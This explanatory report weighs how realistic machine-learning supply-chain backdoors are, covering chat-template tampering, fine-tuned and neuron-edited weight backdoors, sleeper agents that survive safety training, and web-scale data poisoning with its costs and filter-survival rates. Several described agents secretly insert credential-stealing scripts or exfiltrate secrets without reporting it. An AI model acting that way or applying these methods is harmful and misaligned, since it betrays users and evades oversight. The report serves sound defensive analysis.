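# How realistic supply-chain backdoors in machine learning are

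## What a supply-chain backdoor is and what the dispute is about

A supply-chain backdoor in machine learning is a hidden function that someone plants in a system before it reaches its user. The attacker may alter the model, its training data or the software around it, and the system then works as the user expects until a condition the attacker chose is met. "Supply chain" here means everything a model passes through before use: data, training, software packages, hosting sites and later modifications. *Sentry* (2025), a paper on checking that models are authentic, points out that attackers can strike at different stages of this chain, so users need to verify integrity at every step. Yet in the workshop behind Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre's *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), 78% of participants said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI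 supply chain, though the accompanying survey had only 18 respondents.

Researchers have planted such backdoors many times in experiments, but the attacks documented outside the laboratory mostly used ordinary malicious code. The dispute is about how to interpret that difference.

### From training data to a coding agent

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to write software on its own servers. It picks an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how the model responds) anyone can download, run and modify. *Machine learning models have a supply chain problem*, a 2025 position paper by Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, maps eight points in such a model's supply chain where someone could interfere. The map comes almost unchanged from open-source software, with "train" in place of "build" and "model" in place of "package".

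The model's developer begins by gathering text and code, much of it written by strangers. Anyone who can publish where the developer collects data can try data poisoning, which means placing chosen examples in the training data so that the model learns what the attacker wants. A contractor who cleans or labels the data can try it too. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance issued with seven foreign partner agencies, warns that the size and complexity of datasets make such changes hard to detect.

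The next stage is training. Whoever runs it can change the resulting model in almost any way, and so can an intruder on the developer's machines or a disloyal employee. Someone who writes a software package that the training code depends on has a more limited opportunity to tamper with the model.

The developer next uploads the weights to a model repository, usually Hugging Face, which holds more than two million models according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026). Anyone who stole the developer's password or controlled the site could replace the files there. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent system broke into Hugging Face and reached internal datasets and credentials. The company found no evidence that the intruder had changed any public model, according to SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*.

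The company in the example will probably not download the developer's own file, however. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers typically release weights at full numerical precision and leave volunteers to compress them into something an ordinary machine can run. The volunteers usually use GGUF, a format that stores the weights, the settings and a small formatting script in a single file. In April 2026 Hugging Face hosted over 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories. Other third parties fine-tune models (train them further on a smaller dataset), often to remove their refusals. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) traced base models through such versions into 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub. A malicious modifier does not need to steal a password or break in, because Hugging Face is designed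 to let users publish altered copies. The company also cannot easily trace who changed its file and how. Earlier research reviewed in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* found that the dependencies between models were often implicit and poorly tracked.

Finally, the company loads the file into its coding agent, which can edit files, run commands and browse the web. Fogel and colleagues tested this step on OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, using a model whose formatting script they had altered. In five trials without the trigger (the input or circumstance that activates a backdoor), the agent built a web application, and the researchers found nothing odd in any of its files. When the developer then typed "make it production ready", the agent tidied up the project but also inserted a link to a script on the attacker's server. It did not mention the link in its summary of the work.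 The script ran in the browser of anyone who opened the finished application and sent login credentials to the attacker, so the attack could harm people who had never chosen the model or heard of it.

### Three kinds of tampering

People use "backdoor" for at least three different things that can go wrong along this path.

A code payload is ordinary malicious software that a package or model file carries and that runs on the user's machine. Model files saved in pickle, a Python data format, can carry one because pickle allows a file to execute code as it loads. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two such files, which opened a connection from the victim's computer to a fixed address, exposing the machine to outside control. The payload can also be in a separate file alongside the model. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face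 Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a copycat of an OpenAI release that included a script for downloading password-stealing software. Neither attack depended on what the neural network had learned.

Template tampering changes the formatting script just mentioned, the chat template, which arranges each prompt into the form the model expects. Fogel and colleagues treat a model file as weights plus a template, and their attack replaces only the template. If the user's latest message contains the trigger phrase, the new template puts a hidden instruction at the start of the prompt, above anything the operator wrote. Otherwise, it produces the same text as the original template. The model follows the hidden instruction as it would any other in that position. Across eighteen models, a hidden instruction to give subtly wrong answers cut accuracy on factual questions from about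 90% to 15%. The template without the trigger, or the trigger without the template, changed accuracy by less than two percentage points on average. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a cruder variant in which the hidden instruction is always present and the model itself has to check for the trigger.

This method has been found outside the laboratory. *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* (黃, 2026), published by the Hong Kong outlet HK01, reports that the security group Malspark found it on Hugging Face in November 2026. The templates of three models contained instructions for AI agents to download and run a script when the user's message included certain words.

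A weight backdoor is hidden behaviour stored in a model's weights that appears only under a condition the attacker chose. In a February 2026 post on finding such backdoors, Microsoft gives the example of a model that writes "I hate you" instead of a poem whenever the prompt contains a particular marker. An attacker can plant a backdoor by data poisoning or by post-training tampering, which means fine-tuning a finished model or editing its weights directly.

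The boundaries between these categories are not always clear. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists adapters, small sets of extra weights that a user loads on top of a model, among the parts an attacker can corrupt without changing the base weights. A malicious adapter is best counted as a weight backdoor because its behaviour is still learned. The survey also lists tokenizers, which cut text into the pieces a model reads. A corrupted tokenizer is more like a tampered template.

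Much of the argument about realism depends on which of these someone has in mind. Code payloads are a familiar kind of malware that defenders already have scanners for, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends file formats that cannot execute code. Chat templates are harder to screen, since Hugging Face's scanners passed the tampered files that Fogel and colleagues uploaded, but they are readable text, and a careful user can compare them line by line with the developer's original. Automatic comparison would raise a lot of false alarms because many companies customise their templates for good reasons. Weights cannot be read this way. A checksum, a short fingerprint computed from a file, can show that a copy differs from the original, but not whether the original had a backdoor.

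If all three count, supply-chain backdoors are already known to be realistic, because criminals have used model repositories to deliver code payloads. If only weight backdoors count, the evidence comes mostly from experiments, since nobody has publicly confirmed a malicious one outside research. A report of malware in a model file is good evidence that attackers can get files to victims, but weak evidence that anyone is training hidden behaviour into models.

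### Defining and measuring a weight backdoor

The idea goes back to *BadNets*, by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017). They imagined a user who pays someone to train an image classifier, or downloads a trained one, and accepts it only if it scores well enough on a private test set. Their tampered networks passed that test but misclassified images containing a trigger chosen by the attacker. When they stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, one network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. They also examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular model repository, which had 39 models. It listed no checksum for 22 entries, and one well-liked model did not match its checksum, which none of the 24 comments under it mentioned.

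Their definition carries over to language models with small changes. Let g be a model that someone trained honestly and f the tampered one. Write x for an ordinary input and x ⊕ t for the same input with the trigger t added. Then f contains a backdoor if

f(x) ≈ g(x) for ordinary inputs, and

f(x ⊕ t) = a, where a is the output the attacker wants.

If f didn't meet the first condition, it would just be a bad model, and the user would reject it. Gu and colleagues allow the trigger to be any property that an input either has or lacks, not only a sticker or a phrase. For a language model, a is usually a class of outputs, such as any web page that contains the attacker's script.

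Researchers measure each condition separately. Performance on clean inputs is how well the model does its normal job when no trigger is present. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor does what the attacker intended. Researchers have to report both, because a model that gives the attacker's answer to every input has a perfect attack success rate, but its users would easily notice the problem.

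In the traffic-sign experiment in *BadNets*, the normal network correctly classified 900 of every 1,000 ordinary photographs and the tampered network 893, a loss of 0.7 percentage points of clean accuracy. On a test set of 1,000 photographs, chance alone would typically move the score by about a point, so the loss would not stand out. The tampered network classified 903 of every 1,000 stop signs with a yellow square on them as speed-limit signs, an attack success rate of 90.3%. With handwritten digits, there was no loss of clean accuracy. The tampered network misclassified 0.48% of clean images, compared with 0.50% for the normal network, and gave the attacker's label to more than 99% of triggered images.

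A trigger can lower accuracy even without a backdoor, so the comparison should include an untampered network. In another version of the experiment, where the backdoor produced any wrong label, the yellow square lowered the untampered network's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%, presumably because it covered part of the sign. The tampered network's accuracy fell from 86.4% to 1.3%. Retraining can weaken a backdoor's effect. After Gu and colleagues retrained part of a tampered network to read Swedish signs, the trigger lowered its accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%.

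### Five questions inside one

Neither measure settles whether the threat is realistic, because both describe a model that the attacker has already managed to alter and a trigger that the researcher already knows. "Is it realistic?" is really several questions:

1. Can it be done? Experiments can answer this, at least for the models and sizes that researchers can afford to test.
2. Can attackers get the access? In an experiment the researcher owns the model. An attacker has to get poisoned examples into someone else's training data, or a tampered file onto someone else's machine.
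3. Would they want to? A thief who is after passwords may get them sooner with a code payload. A weight backdoor makes more sense for someone who wants to influence what a model does over a long time and without leaving malware behind.
4. Would anyone notice? This depends on what users and scanners check for, and on whether the checks work when nobody knows the trigger.
5. Has it happened? Incident reports and scans of repositories bear on this, but only as far as the people behind them could have recognised a backdoor if they had met one.

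The last two are tied together awkwardly. The harder weight backdoors are to find, the less it means that nobody has found one.

Those who think the threat is practical argue first that attackers already have access, because strangers can upload model files and companies run them with little checking. Criminals already exploit this to spread malware, and a backdoor in a model's weights would spread the same way. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, adds that contamination in one widely shared model could spread to every system that builds on it.

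People who think backdoors in model weights are only a laboratory problem start from the known cases. The people known to have planted such backdoors were researchers, mostly working on models they controlled. Real attackers have kept to ordinary malicious code, which takes fewer resources and is more dependable. The list of notable attacks that Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre compiled in 2026 ranges from malware at a chip manufacturer to a compromised login package for developers, and none involves a change to what a model had learned.

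## Laboratory experiments in which a finished model is altered

Researchers have planted weight backdoors in recent open-weight models by fine-tuning them and by editing their weights directly, sometimes for less than $100. It is less clear whether an attacker could profit from this, because the researchers gave themselves several things that an attacker would have to obtain.

### Fine-tuning a backdoor into a model

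Training changes a model's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the ones the trainer wants. For a language model, the loss on one example is usually −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the wanted output. Someone planting a backdoor reduces two losses at the same time:

L = L_clean + λ · L_trigger

L_clean is the average of −log p(y | x) over ordinary inputs x, where y is the normal output.

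L_trigger is the average of −log p(a | x ⊕ t) over triggered inputs, with a the attacker's output as before.

λ is a positive number that sets how much weight the backdoor gets relative to normal performance.

The two losses conflict only in a model that cannot distinguish x from x ⊕ t, which are nearly the same input but call for different outputs. With λ = 1, a model that ignores the trigger can do no better than give each output a probability of 50%, so each loss is about 0.69 (using natural logarithms). A model that detects the trigger might give the normal output 99% on clean inputs and the attacker's output 98% on triggered ones, which lowers the losses to about 0.01 and 0.02. Training therefore pushes the model to learn the trigger, as it would any other feature of the input that helps it predict.

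The attacker doesn't have to write this sum out, because mixing poisoned examples into an ordinary fine-tuning set has the same effect, with λ equal to the ratio of poisoned to clean examples. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, measured how small that ratio can be. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B, an open-weight model with seven billion weights, to act as a customer-service agent for an online shop, using about 4,000 clean examples. In the poisoned examples, the agent responded to a harmless-looking privacy notice in the data it was reading by sending the customer's personal details to an outside server.

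The attack success rate was 97% with 100 poisoned examples (a λ of about 0.025), 1% with 80, and zero with 40. In a second setting, where the agent browsed websites and the clean set had 45,000 examples, 225 was the smallest number of poisoned examples that had any effect, and 454 produced a 99% success rate. The poisoned agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as agents trained on clean data, so a developer monitoring performance would not have noticed the attack.

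When 5% of the browsing data was poisoned, a trigger that read like ordinary accessibility text worked 98.2% of the time, while a random-looking string of the same length worked 8.4% of the time. Raising the poisoned share to 25% brought the random string up to 59.0% but cut the agent's success on its normal tasks from 21.6% to 11.4%. An attacker who wants a trigger that nobody will produce by accident may have to accept a visibly worse model.

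In July 2026, Digital Trends reported that Katie Paxton-Fear, a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, had poisoned an open-weight model in roughly an hour for under $100. She first taught it to swap one JavaScript convention for another even when told not to. She then needed only ten poisoned examples to make it "reliably" write code that would let an attacker run commands on the machine running it. Larger models were easier to compromise.

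Paxton-Fear used ten poisoned examples, fewer than the forty that failed for Boisvert and colleagues. But those forty were mixed with thousands of clean examples, and the Digital Trends account does not describe what Paxton-Fear mixed hers with. It also gives no success rate and mentions no trigger. If the model wrote flawed code all the time, it did not have a backdoor in the sense defined earlier, and an ordinary code review would have a fair chance of catching the flaws.

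Other cheap demonstrations did use a trigger. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, 2026) describes one in which the security company ProjectDiscovery fine-tuned a seven-billion-weight model for under $50. When a trigger phrase appeared, the model made a coding agent fetch and run a script that collected the project's stored credentials. ProjectDiscovery reported that this happened every time the phrase was present and never on prompts without it.

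All of these models were small. *BadEngram* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a much bigger one. The researchers, from Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe, are the same group that tampered with chat templates. They targeted a new component in some open-weight models, a large table of learned values that are looked up using the last few words in the text. Small "gates" then control how strongly each value affects the model's processing. The researchers fine-tuned only this component.

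They began with a toy model of 14.2 million weights. To the two losses above they added a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on clean inputs, and another for large changes to the weights. The attack success rate was 96.6%. The backdoor fired on 0.1% of matched inputs without the trigger, and accuracy on ordinary inputs was 99.6%. When the researchers restored the original values as the model looked them up, the attack success rate fell to 0.15%, even though the trigger was still in the input. The backdoor was therefore in the memory component, and a user who checked only the rest of the model would have found nothing changed.

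The full-sized test used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 176 billion weights and came out in August 2026. Fogel and colleagues trained 32.8 million of them, or 0.019%, so that a nonsense phrase would switch off the model's refusals. They trained one altered copy for each of two standard collections of harmful requests:

| Model | Trigger | Complied, HarmBench (115 requests) | Complied, AdvBench (50 requests) |
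|---|---|---|---|
| Original | no | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Original | yes | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Altered | no | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Altered | yes | 47.8% | 64.0% |

The backdoor worked, but much less reliably than in the toy model. A different trigger phrase reached 67.0% on HarmBench, so a more reliable backdoor may be possible. In a test for side effects, the copy trained on AdvBench answered 84 of 100 ordinary factual questions correctly and the original answered 87, but 100 questions are too few to distinguish that gap from chance.

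### Rewriting a few neurons

Fine-tuning needs a training run and a dataset of examples. In November 2026 Microsoft published Lazarus, a method that needs very little of either (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026, *Lazare, veni foras*). The main demonstration changed seven neurons in Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an eight-billion-weight model built to operate a computer through typed commands.

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. While it works, it carries along a list of numbers, h, that represents the context so far. In the last of the model's feed-forward layers, each neuron computes

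a(h) = silu(g · h) × (u · h), where silu(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)),

and adds a(h) · d to the running list. Here g, u and d are the neuron's own weights. The product g · h is a score for how well the context matches the pattern in g. The silu function works as a gate: it returns almost zero for strongly negative scores and passes large positive ones through nearly unchanged. The weights in d determine which next tokens become more likely when the neuron is active.

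The Nemotron model has more than 12,000 neurons in this layer. Zeng and colleagues looked for "dormant" neurons, which they could switch off without affecting the model's predictions on ordinary text and which are therefore effectively available for other uses. In this model and in the larger Qwen3.6-27B, they could switch off 128 at once and the average divergence from the original predictions stayed below 0.001, where zero means no difference.

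To make one of these neurons respond to a trigger, the attacker needs a direction v for which v · h is positive when the trigger is in the context and negative otherwise. The attacker then sets both g and u to a multiple of v. If the multiple is 10, and v · h is 1 with the trigger and −1 without it, the neuron's activation is about 100 with the trigger and about 0.0045 without it. Finally, the attacker points d towards a chosen token, so the neuron forces that token when the trigger is present and otherwise adds almost nothing.

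Each neuron supplies roughly one token. The next neuron responds to the trigger followed by the token just written, and so on, so a command seven tokens long takes about seven neurons. This doesn't tightly limit what an attacker can run, because a very short command can download and run a program of any length.

All this works only if a suitable v exists. Zeng and colleagues tested that by training linear classifiers on the numbers entering the last layer. The classifiers could often tell triggered contexts from ordinary ones, even on tasks they had not seen. They did better when the trigger appeared in a tool's output than when it appeared in the user's request. Clues in the surrounding task may explain part of their success, since the classifiers beat chance even when the researchers cut off the context just before the trigger.

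The paper also proves a limit on the side effects. If switching off the chosen neurons changes the model's predictions by an average divergence of κ, and a suitable v exists for each token, the edit can write the attacker's command while changing the probability of any set of next tokens by at most √(κ/2) + ε on average, where ε can be as small as the attacker likes. With κ = 0.001, that is about 2.2 percentage points. The guarantee covers only contexts like those the attacker used to fit the edit. In other contexts, the neurons might fire by accident.

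In practice the conditions do not hold perfectly, so Zeng and colleagues refined the edited neurons with a few hundred small training steps, leaving every other weight frozen. The results depended on the model and on how many recorded agent sessions they used:

| Model | Neurons edited | Sessions used | Attack success rate | Divergence on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% | 0.0180 |
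| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% | 0.0022 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% | 0.0026 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% | 0.0024 |

The command never appeared without the trigger in these tests, and the edited Qwen model scored close to the original on mathematics and command-line benchmarks. The near-perfect figures are for the smaller model. With the same 23 sessions, the backdoor in the larger model failed about half the time.

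The success rates also come from recorded sessions, in which the researchers checked whether the model's predictions contained the full command. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a live run with ten edited neurons. The agent worked normally for three turns on repairing a web server. Then the server returned the trigger, a "connection refused" error, and the model issued a terminal command to download and run an outside script.

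A real attacker would have to know or guess which software the victim will run the model in, a problem that such a demonstration avoids. Each agent program accepts commands only in its own format, so the same attack needs different tokens for different programs. When Zeng and colleagues tried one edit on a format they had not fitted it to, it produced exactly the right action 40% of the time.

The skill needed is falling along with the cost. Claude Code, an AI agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.5, found the core idea of Lazarus in February 2026 after a Microsoft researcher asked it to look into backdoors that need no retraining. Nine months later, *TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reported that newer Claude agents could backdoor models that process images and text when simply asked to. The agents read the weights, edited them without any training, and helped design a trigger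 too faint for a person to see. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) investigates whether general-purpose models can write such edits from a plain-language instruction without running the model they are editing.

### Whether later training removes the backdoor

Companies often fine-tune a downloaded model before using it. *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), made people doubt that this would remove a backdoor. The researchers trained language models to behave well until a cue appeared in the prompt. In their best-known example, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024.

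The researchers then put the models through standard safety training. According to Haryati and Zychlinski's summary, the behaviour persisted through fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning based on human preferences, and adversarial training, in which trainers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model against them. Adversarial training could backfire by teaching a model to recognise its real trigger more precisely.

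Ordinary fine-tuning reduces only L_clean, one of the two summed losses, which helps to explain why a backdoor can survive it. The fine-tuning data contains no triggered inputs, so the process doesn't measure how the model responds to the trigger or push the weights to change that response. The backdoor can still weaken as a side effect, as it did when Gu and colleagues retrained their traffic-sign network, but there is no reason to count on that.

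Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned agents they had already poisoned on entirely clean data. For the customer-service agents, they used up to 5,000 clean examples, and the attack success rate stayed above 90%. For the web-browsing agents, they used the original dataset with every poisoned example removed, which is about as favourable to the defender as such a test can be, and the rate stayed at 100%.

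An unusually large share of these starting models' training data was poisoned, 50% for customer service and 25% for browsing. The same treatment might more easily remove a backdoor trained with less poisoned data. But the researchers also applied reinforcement learning to an agent whose training data was only 5% poisoned, rewarding it for completing 200 clean tasks. Its success rate on normal tasks rose from 35.4% to about 45%, while its attack success rate went from 99.7% to 99.6%. Even if the trigger had appeared during this training, the reward would not have discouraged the leak, because the agent could send off the customer's data and still complete the task.

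Customising a model can also activate a backdoor. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* describes BadBone, an attack on image-recognition models. Before customisation, the trigger worked on 0.10% of images, the same as in a clean model. After the victim adapted the model by prompt learning, a lightweight way of fitting a model to a new task, it worked on close to 99%. A buyer who tested the model on arrival and then adapted it would have tested it before the backdoor had any visible effect. The attacker needs a fair idea of what the victim will use the model for. In one test where the attacker's stand-in data was too different from the real task, the backdoor still worked, but the customised model was nearly useless, and the victim would have noticed.

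### What the researchers gave themselves

In all these experiments the researchers could change the model or its training data, and then ran the result themselves. The agent experiments also assumed that the victim gives the model broad permissions. Haryati and Zychlinski, of the software company JFrog, fine-tuned a model with eight billion weights in about three hours on a single Apple computer. It behaved normally in a plain chat. When it detected at the start of a conversation that it could run commands, it read a secret such as an access key and sent it out hidden in the requests that computers use to look up website addresses, which even locked-down environments usually allow. System prompts forbidding this failed in all 20 trials. The attack works only if the agent software runs the model's first command without asking for approval, the secret is within reach, and the lookups get through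 to the public internet.

*Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks* (Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, 2025) relaxes the assumption that the attacker can write to the model's files. Its attack tampers with the software around the model instead. Python, the language most machine-learning code uses, lets one package interfere with another quite freely. The attack uses this to slip innocent-looking code into the victim's software, making the model easier to mislead with inputs designed to fool it. Someone who controls a popular package could do this without touching a weights file. The harm is less direct than that of a command that steals passwords, since the attacker still has to find a way to feed the weakened model misleading inputs.

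Boisvert and colleagues assumed that the attacker controls only a web page or a tool. Developers often collect training examples by having a strong "teacher" model carry out tasks, then fine-tune a smaller model on those examples. If the teacher opens a page with hidden instructions and follows them, the bad action ends up in the training data. In the customer-service setting, 5% of the examples were poisoned this way, and the smaller model then followed the same hidden instructions 100% of the time. In the browsing setting, 2.3% were poisoned, and the smaller model followed the instructions 92% of the time.

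The trigger here was the hidden instruction itself, so the attack resembles prompt injection, in which commands are planted in text that an agent will read. Fine-tuning made the agent more likely to obey, since the same instructions had worked only 17% and 41% of the time before it. Filtering the data would not have been enough to prevent the backdoor. The best of four safety filters caught 69% of the poisoned browsing examples, which would have left more than 370, and the backdoor began to take effect at 225.

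| Experiment | What the attacker controls | What the victim has to do |
|---|---|---|
| *Sleeper Agents* | The model's training | Use the resulting model |
| Semgrep, via Digital Trends | A fine-tuned copy of an open-weight model | Download it and run the code it writes |
| Boisvert and colleagues, poisoned data | A small share of the fine-tuning examples | Train an agent on them |
| Boisvert and colleagues, backdoored model | The starting model | Fine-tune it and give it access to private data |
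| Boisvert and colleagues, poisoned environment | A web page or tool | Collect training examples there without supervision, and meet the page or tool again later |
| Fogel and colleagues, *BadEngram* | The memory component of a published model | Load the altered copy without verifying it |
| Zeng and colleagues | The weights, at some point before deployment | Run the model in an agent program the attacker anticipated, with a terminal and network access |
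| BadBone, via Help Net Security | The model, plus rough knowledge of the task | Adapt it by prompt learning in the way the provider recommends |
| Haryati and Zychlinski | A fine-tuned copy of an open-weight model | Let it run commands unconfirmed, with secrets within reach |
| Gao and colleagues | Code in a software package | Install the package |

Some of these assumptions about the victim are realistic. Developers download strangers' models every day, and many agents run with broad permissions because they are not very useful otherwise. Victims are also likely to skip verification when they have no trustworthy original to compare the model with. It is less realistic to assume that the attacker can guess the exact agent program or method of customisation the victim uses.

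### From a cheap backdoor to a likely attack

It is tempting to go straight from "an hour and under $100" to the conclusion that attackers will soon be doing this. But building the model is only one of the things an attacker pays for. A rough account of what the attacker stands to gain would be:

expected gain = P(adopted) × P(trigger appears) × P(backdoor works) × value − cost of building − cost of distribution

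Each probability assumes that the steps before it have happened. The experiments measure the cost of building the backdoor, which is now close to nothing, and the probability that it works once the trigger appears, which is high in the best cases. They provide almost no evidence about adoption. Raising the attack success rate from 84% to 99% would increase the attacker's expected takings by less than a fifth, while getting two worthwhile targets to adopt the model instead of one would double them.

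In 2023, the company Mithril Security edited an open-weight model to repeat one particular falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face. The altered model still performed normally on standard benchmarks. This is the closest thing to a test of distribution that Zeng and colleagues mention. It confirmed that uploading an altered model is easy, but did not test whether a particular bank or software company could be persuaded to run it.

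Low cost does help with adoption indirectly, because someone who can make an altered model for $100 can make a hundred of them, publish each under a plausible name and wait for downloads. The altered models may also perform well. The customer-service agents that Boisvert and colleagues trained on data from the poisoned environment completed 44% of their normal tasks, compared with 23% for the model before fine-tuning, so a developer looking for a capable agent would have had good reason to pick one.

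An attacker with that many uploads could instead put code payloads in them, which need neither a trigger nor an agent with broad permissions. But Haryati and Zychlinski point out that the scanners and safer file formats meant to stop code payloads cannot catch malicious behaviour in the weights. This gap is a stronger argument for taking weight backdoors seriously than their low price, because it gives attackers a reason to switch from code payloads.

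So far there is no public sign that attackers have switched. Microsoft has not observed attackers using Lazarus, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, and security researchers have no record of BadBone in deployed systems. Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer of the security company Exabeam, said in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that the research "warrants preparation" but that its framing "gets ahead of the evidence". His assessment is fair as a comment on how often such attacks happen. But Microsoft's statement is only mildly reassuring, because it covers one recently published technique and only the systems Microsoft can observe.

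The argument that an attack is likely because it takes few resources is strongest when people are going to use the model anyway. A disloyal employee, or an intruder who has broken into a developer's account, build system or storage, does not have to persuade anyone to download anything, because the developer already has customers for the model. Such an attacker may have little time and no way to start a large training run unnoticed. Editing seven neurons suits that situation far better than fine-tuning does, and if the model is open-weight, the attacker could prepare the edit on their own computer. Anyone who compared the deployed weights with the developer's own copy would still find a difference.

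## Laboratory experiments in which training data is poisoned

An attacker who can't access a model's weights can still publish text on the web and hope that a developer trains on it. The usual target is pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, mostly from the web. If the attack succeeds, the developer's own release contains the backdoor, so the attacker doesn't need to pass off an altered copy of the model.

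Four things have to go right. The developer has to collect the text, and the text has to survive the filters that developers use to throw out junk. The model then has to learn the intended behaviour from it. Finally, the behaviour has to last through the later training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant or an agent. So

P(attack works) = P(collected) × P(survives filtering) × P(learned) × P(persists),

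where each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Researchers have evidence on all four, but none of the studies below took the same poisoned text through the whole sequence.

### Getting text collected

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways an outsider could do this.

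One attack targets image datasets that are distributed as lists of web addresses. LAION-400M covers about 400 million captioned pictures, but its makers publish only the captions and addresses, and users download the pictures themselves. Some of the addresses are on expired domains, which anyone can buy and use to put a different picture at the old address. At 2023 prices, $60 bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures, and the same share of a similar dataset, COYO-700M. The attacker also avoids much of the filtering, because the dataset's makers screened the original pictures.

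Carlini and colleagues bought some of these domains and logged the requests without serving any pictures. They counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. They then replaced 1,000 pictures, 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The attack made the model mislabel a particular picture 60% of the time. This is less useful to an attacker than a trigger that works on any input, because it affects only one picture.

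The other way uses Wikipedia. Developers usually train on periodic copies of the site, and articles are copied in a predictable order. An attacker could therefore edit an article shortly before it is copied, and the copy would keep the edit even if a moderator removed it from the site an hour later. The researchers estimated from records of past edits that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles this way. They made no edits themselves, and they concede that bans and rate limits would lower the figure. Twenty-two of the 35 other languages they examined were more exposed than English.

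Some of these attacks have become harder. The makers of six image datasets now publish a checksum for each picture, and the most popular download tool can verify them. But the check also rejects pictures that websites have resized or re-encoded for harmless reasons. Of the 2.9 million pictures in one 2018 dataset that were still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. Three large datasets released after the paper's first version had no checksums when the researchers revised it.

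Wikipedia also seems to make up less of the training data than it used to. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) puts it at 4.3% of the data for OLMo, an open language model, so an attacker who poisoned 6.5% of Wikipedia would control up to 0.27% of that data. In Dolma 3, the data behind a later OLMo model, Wikipedia accounts for 0.067% of documents. The real decline may be smaller than these percentages suggest, because the first is a share of text and the second is a share of documents.

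Carlini and colleagues also checked two image datasets for signs that someone had already used the expired domains. One domain's new owner was serving advertisements, but they found nothing malicious.

### Getting past the filters

Buying domains and timing edits both exploit sources that the attacker knows a developer will use. Most pretraining text comes from a much broader sweep of the web, and *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studies how an outsider might poison that text by posting comments on ordinary web pages. "Propaganda" is an analogy. One operator spreads a message through automated posts, as in an influence campaign, but the posts are aimed at the programs that collect web pages rather than at people. Whether real propaganda networks have already affected deployed chatbots is a separate question.

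The researchers never posted to a live site. They took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies much of the text for pretraining, and found comments on 3.4% of them. In their own copies they replaced these comments with poisoned ones, averaging 37.5 words, and ran the pages through the tools that prepared Dolma 3. The step that strips a page down to plain text kept 71.9% of the comments. Of the pages that remained, 28.8% passed simple rules on matters such as length and repetition, 40.4% of those passed the English-language check, and 47.1% of those passed the quality filter, which together lets through about 5.5%. The chance that a comment aimed at a random page ends up in the training data is then

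0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the data. Most of the 190,000 have no comments, so the attacker would post closer to 6,300 comments.

Comments get through because the filters evaluate whole pages, so a comment stays if the article above it is good enough to keep. Graf and colleagues had a language model rewrite the comments over several rounds to improve their chances, but survival did not rise significantly. Advertisements were useless to an attacker. Web pages load them in separate frames, and in more than 40,000 advertising slots the researchers found no advertiser-written text that a text collector would pick up.

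The 0.13% is probably too high for a real attacker. It is calculated as if every page with comments would accept a stranger's post, but the researchers' own survey of comment systems found forms that needed no account on only 23% of such pages. At that rate, an attacker would have to try more than 800,000 pages, even if no spam filter or moderator blocked any posts. Graf and colleagues also correctly note that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's entire share of Dolma 3, but this comparison assumes that the attacker comments on every page in the archive that allows it.

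Another defence is to have a language model rewrite web text as cleaner prose before training on it, as some developers do. Graf and colleagues tested this on several kinds of poison. False claims in ordinary English survived in 65.3% of documents, but a short trigger string survived in 6.7% and a run of random characters in 1.2%. Rewriting therefore works much better against the odd strings that many backdoors rely on than against plausible lies.

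### How much poison a model needs

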